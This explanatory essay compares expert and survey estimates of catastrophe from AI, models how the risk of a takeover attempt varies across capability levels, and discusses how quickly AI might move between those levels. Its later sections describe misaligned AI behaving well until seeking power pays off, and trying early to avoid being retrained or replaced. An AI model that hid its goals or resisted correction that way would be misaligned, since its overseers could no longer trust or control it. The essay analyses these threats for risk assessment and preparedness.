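The assumed AI can easily change between two questions, as an older survey shows. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of 170 experts from 2012 and 2013. It asked about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within two years of such AI existing, and a 75% chance that they would within 30 years. This forecast compares machines with individuals and requires them to be better by a wide margin.

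The survey's question about harm assumed only AI at the level of a typical person. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of existential catastrophe in the long run and a 13% chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. The abstract gives the sum, about one in three, directly after the forecast of superintelligence, so a reader could easily mistake it for the risk from superintelligence. Many respondents probably did have superintelligence in mind, since they were judging the long run, but the question didn't require it.

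The most widely quoted recent figure comes from a question that doesn't specify whom the AI would surpass. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A researcher who answered 0% may have been picturing a better chatbot, while one who answered 70% may have been picturing a machine more capable than a whole civilization. The answers alone can't show how much of the spread comes from such differences.

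Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. As Kauk points out, the models have probably learned from published surveys and other human writing, so their answers aren't independent support for a higher figure. The added question about causes did mention a level of intelligence. One of its options, which the models chose 88% of the time, referred to "agents far more intelligent than humans", but it didn't specify whether that meant individuals or everyone together.

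*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides better evidence that risk estimates depend on the AI assumed. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely AI was, under two scenarios, to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, a proportionally larger difference.

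The same experts gave a risk five times as high when they imagined AI at about the top of the human range. The institute didn't ask about AI that outperforms organizations or civilization. Its scenarios describe only 2030, so the forecasts for 2100 include the experts' guesses about the 70 years after that.

### Figures that cannot be compared

The table sets these estimates side by side.

| Estimate | AI assumed | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
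|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Existential catastrophe from AI seeking power | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Matches a typical person in most professions | Existential catastrophe | None | 18% (mean) |
| 2023 researcher survey | Not stated | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
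| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |

The 18% risk estimate from Müller and Bostrom's respondents can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5%, because the first assumes that the AI exists, while the second includes a 35% chance that nobody can build it by 2070. Dividing Carlsmith's figure by 0.65 removes that difference and raises it to about 8%. The two estimates still differ in which AI, causes and deadline they cover.

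Risk estimates depend just as much on which outcome is forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe includes an accident that kills a billion people, even if no AI gains power from it, but excludes a bloodless takeover. The institute's panel also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. It put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by the same date at 5%, even with rapid progress.

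*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts over several rounds, set a relatively low threshold for catastrophe, with $100 billion in losses being enough. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) adds that civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. A single cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses could meet the threshold without bringing AI any closer to control over humanity.

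Small changes in a question can matter too. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from one that researchers had answered with 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) warns that the audience was self-selected. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, and they asked their question more than two years after the researchers answered theirs.

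Figures from interviews are even looser. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They include about 20% from Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10% to 20% but called such numbers wild guesses.

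### How long AI might spend between levels

In 2023 Tom Davidson argued on Planned Obsolescence that AI could go from matching experts at AI research to being able to easily overthrow humanity in less than a year. Like Karnofsky, he started from the fact that the computing power used to train a model can run many copies of it. Davidson calculated that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on about 300,000 tasks at once, and expected tens of millions for a model two generations later. If each copy were as capable as an average OpenAI researcher, a staff of hundreds would in effect grow about 100,000-fold.

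Davidson counts AI as expert-level only if each step of the model's processing is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. AI that matches an expert only by reasoning for much longer, or by combining many weaker models, doesn't qualify. Many of today's best results come from long reasoning, so AI could produce expert-level research some time before Davidson's year begins.

The parallelization penalty weakens the argument only somewhat, since with an exponent of 0.5, 100,000 times as many researchers still do 316 times as much work. Steps that nobody can speed up are a bigger obstacle. In another invented example, getting from expert-level AI research to civilization-level superiority would take ten years at today's pace, with a tenth of that time spent waiting for training runs and experiments. It would then take at least a year, however many copies help. If waiting takes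 up 30% of the time, the minimum is three years.

It is uncertain how much of AI research can't be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, much less. AI research is computer science, but its experiments need scarce chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. That limit would still matter because factories need time to make more chips.

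Recent evidence on AI-led research suggests a shorter gap but doesn't establish how short. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The length of tasks that AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But choosing one next step is a much narrower task than running a research program, and the best models did poorly on TASTE, which tested their judgment of whole proposals.

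Other forecasts give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of that year's AI results in mathematics, and might give earlier dates now.

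The panel forecast when AI would surpass individuals, while Davidson estimated how quickly it would go from expert-level research to defeating everyone. Both could be right, because AI could take until 2050 to surpass individuals and then become able to defeat everyone in 2051.

### Why a short gap matters more for preparation

Confusing the levels hardly changes the total if AI moves through them quickly. AI is then unlikely to be at individual or team level on whatever date the estimate uses, so most of the probability moves to civilization level. In the invented example, putting 0.02 on individual level, 0.08 on team level and 0.8 on civilization level gives a total of 7.3%. The careless method, which uses the 0.9 success chance at every level, still gives 8.1%.

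The time AI takes to go from surpassing individuals to surpassing larger groups matters a great deal for deciding when to act. If each step took ten years, governments could watch AI outperform individuals, test it against organizations, and write rules based on what they found. If each step took six months, they might get no useful warning after AI surpassed the best individuals.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book. They compare AI progress to a nuclear reaction. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, so that a reaction that would have died out keeps growing instead. Nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold or how near it is, so they argue against waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental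 task. They also argue that speed doesn't change the outcome, because AI that keeps improving will surpass humanity either way. That conclusion follows only if extra time wouldn't help people make AI safe or defend themselves, which is a main point their critics dispute.

Time is especially valuable because institutions don't speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They also note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings 15 days in advance. A one-month delay would take up less than 1% of a ten-year period but a sixth of a six-month one. Rules for emergency meetings, plans for shutting systems down and agreements between countries would have to exist before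 AI reached the first level.

### AI that waits, and defenses that improve

The example gave AI the same chance of attempting a takeover at every level, which is probably wrong. Carlsmith, like Karnofsky, thinks misaligned AI may behave well until openly seeking power is worth the risk. If the chance of an attempt is instead 0.01 at individual level, 0.05 at team level and 0.2 at civilization level, attempts happen in 8.2% of futures, down from 9%. The total risk still rises from 3.1% to 5.6%, because the AI makes most of its attempts when it is likely to win.

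Waiting has risks for the AI too. If it expects its developer to retrain or replace it next month, a 10% chance of success today may be the best it will get. It might then try early and fail, which could lead governments to stop development before any AI reached civilization level. The formula leaves out this possibility because it allows only one attempt in each future, at the highest level reached.

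People may also strengthen their defenses while AI is between levels. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will block or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. *Why They Disagree* records a more optimistic argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

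Better defenses make a team-level attempt less likely to succeed. They also make civilization level harder to reach, because an AI at that level must outdo people together with their tools. If better defenses halve the team-level success chance to 0.05 and move a tenth of all futures from civilization level down to team level, the total in the original example falls from 3.1% to 2.1%. Lowering the 0.9 chance of success at civilization level for the same reason would count the defenses twice.

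Defenses can also weaken between levels, for example when a ministry loses experienced staff, so a long gap helps only if people use it well.

### Common errors and their signs

Many of these mistakes are hard to see because the speaker never defines the key word. In the podcast interviews that *Why They Disagree* analyzes, speakers left out about 40% of the definitions their arguments needed, compared with 9% of the factual claims. The following signs can help a reader notice these mistakes.

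- An author uses evidence about individuals to support a conclusion about civilization. The argument begins with exam scores or victories over champions and ends with "humanity", and says nothing in between about copies, resources or organization.
- A skeptic demands proof of civilization-level superiority for a route that needs less. A typical sign is the reply that no AI could defeat the US military, when the original worry was that AI would corrupt a laboratory's research or gradually take over a ministry's work.
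- One success chance covers every level. Phrases such as "once AI is smarter than us" often come just before this mistake, which turned 3.1% into 8.1% in the invented example.
- A skeptic treats everything below the top level as harmless. "Superintelligence is decades away, so takeover is too" leaves out the team-level row, which can be the largest one when civilization-level AI is unlikely.
- The same obstacle lowers two inputs. Someone might argue that slow factory construction will keep AI from reaching civilization level, and then use it again to argue that civilization-level AI would lose.
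- The AI comes from the future and its opponents don't. An argument that sets the AI of 2040 against the armies and security software of 2026 has given one side 14 extra years.
- Two probabilities appear together without their definitions. "Researchers say 5%, but insiders say 20%" may compare extinction with any large disaster, or a forecast for 2070 with one that has no deadline.
- An author takes good behavior so far as proof of good motives. Weak AI that would lose a fight has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its record says little about what it would do if it expected to win.
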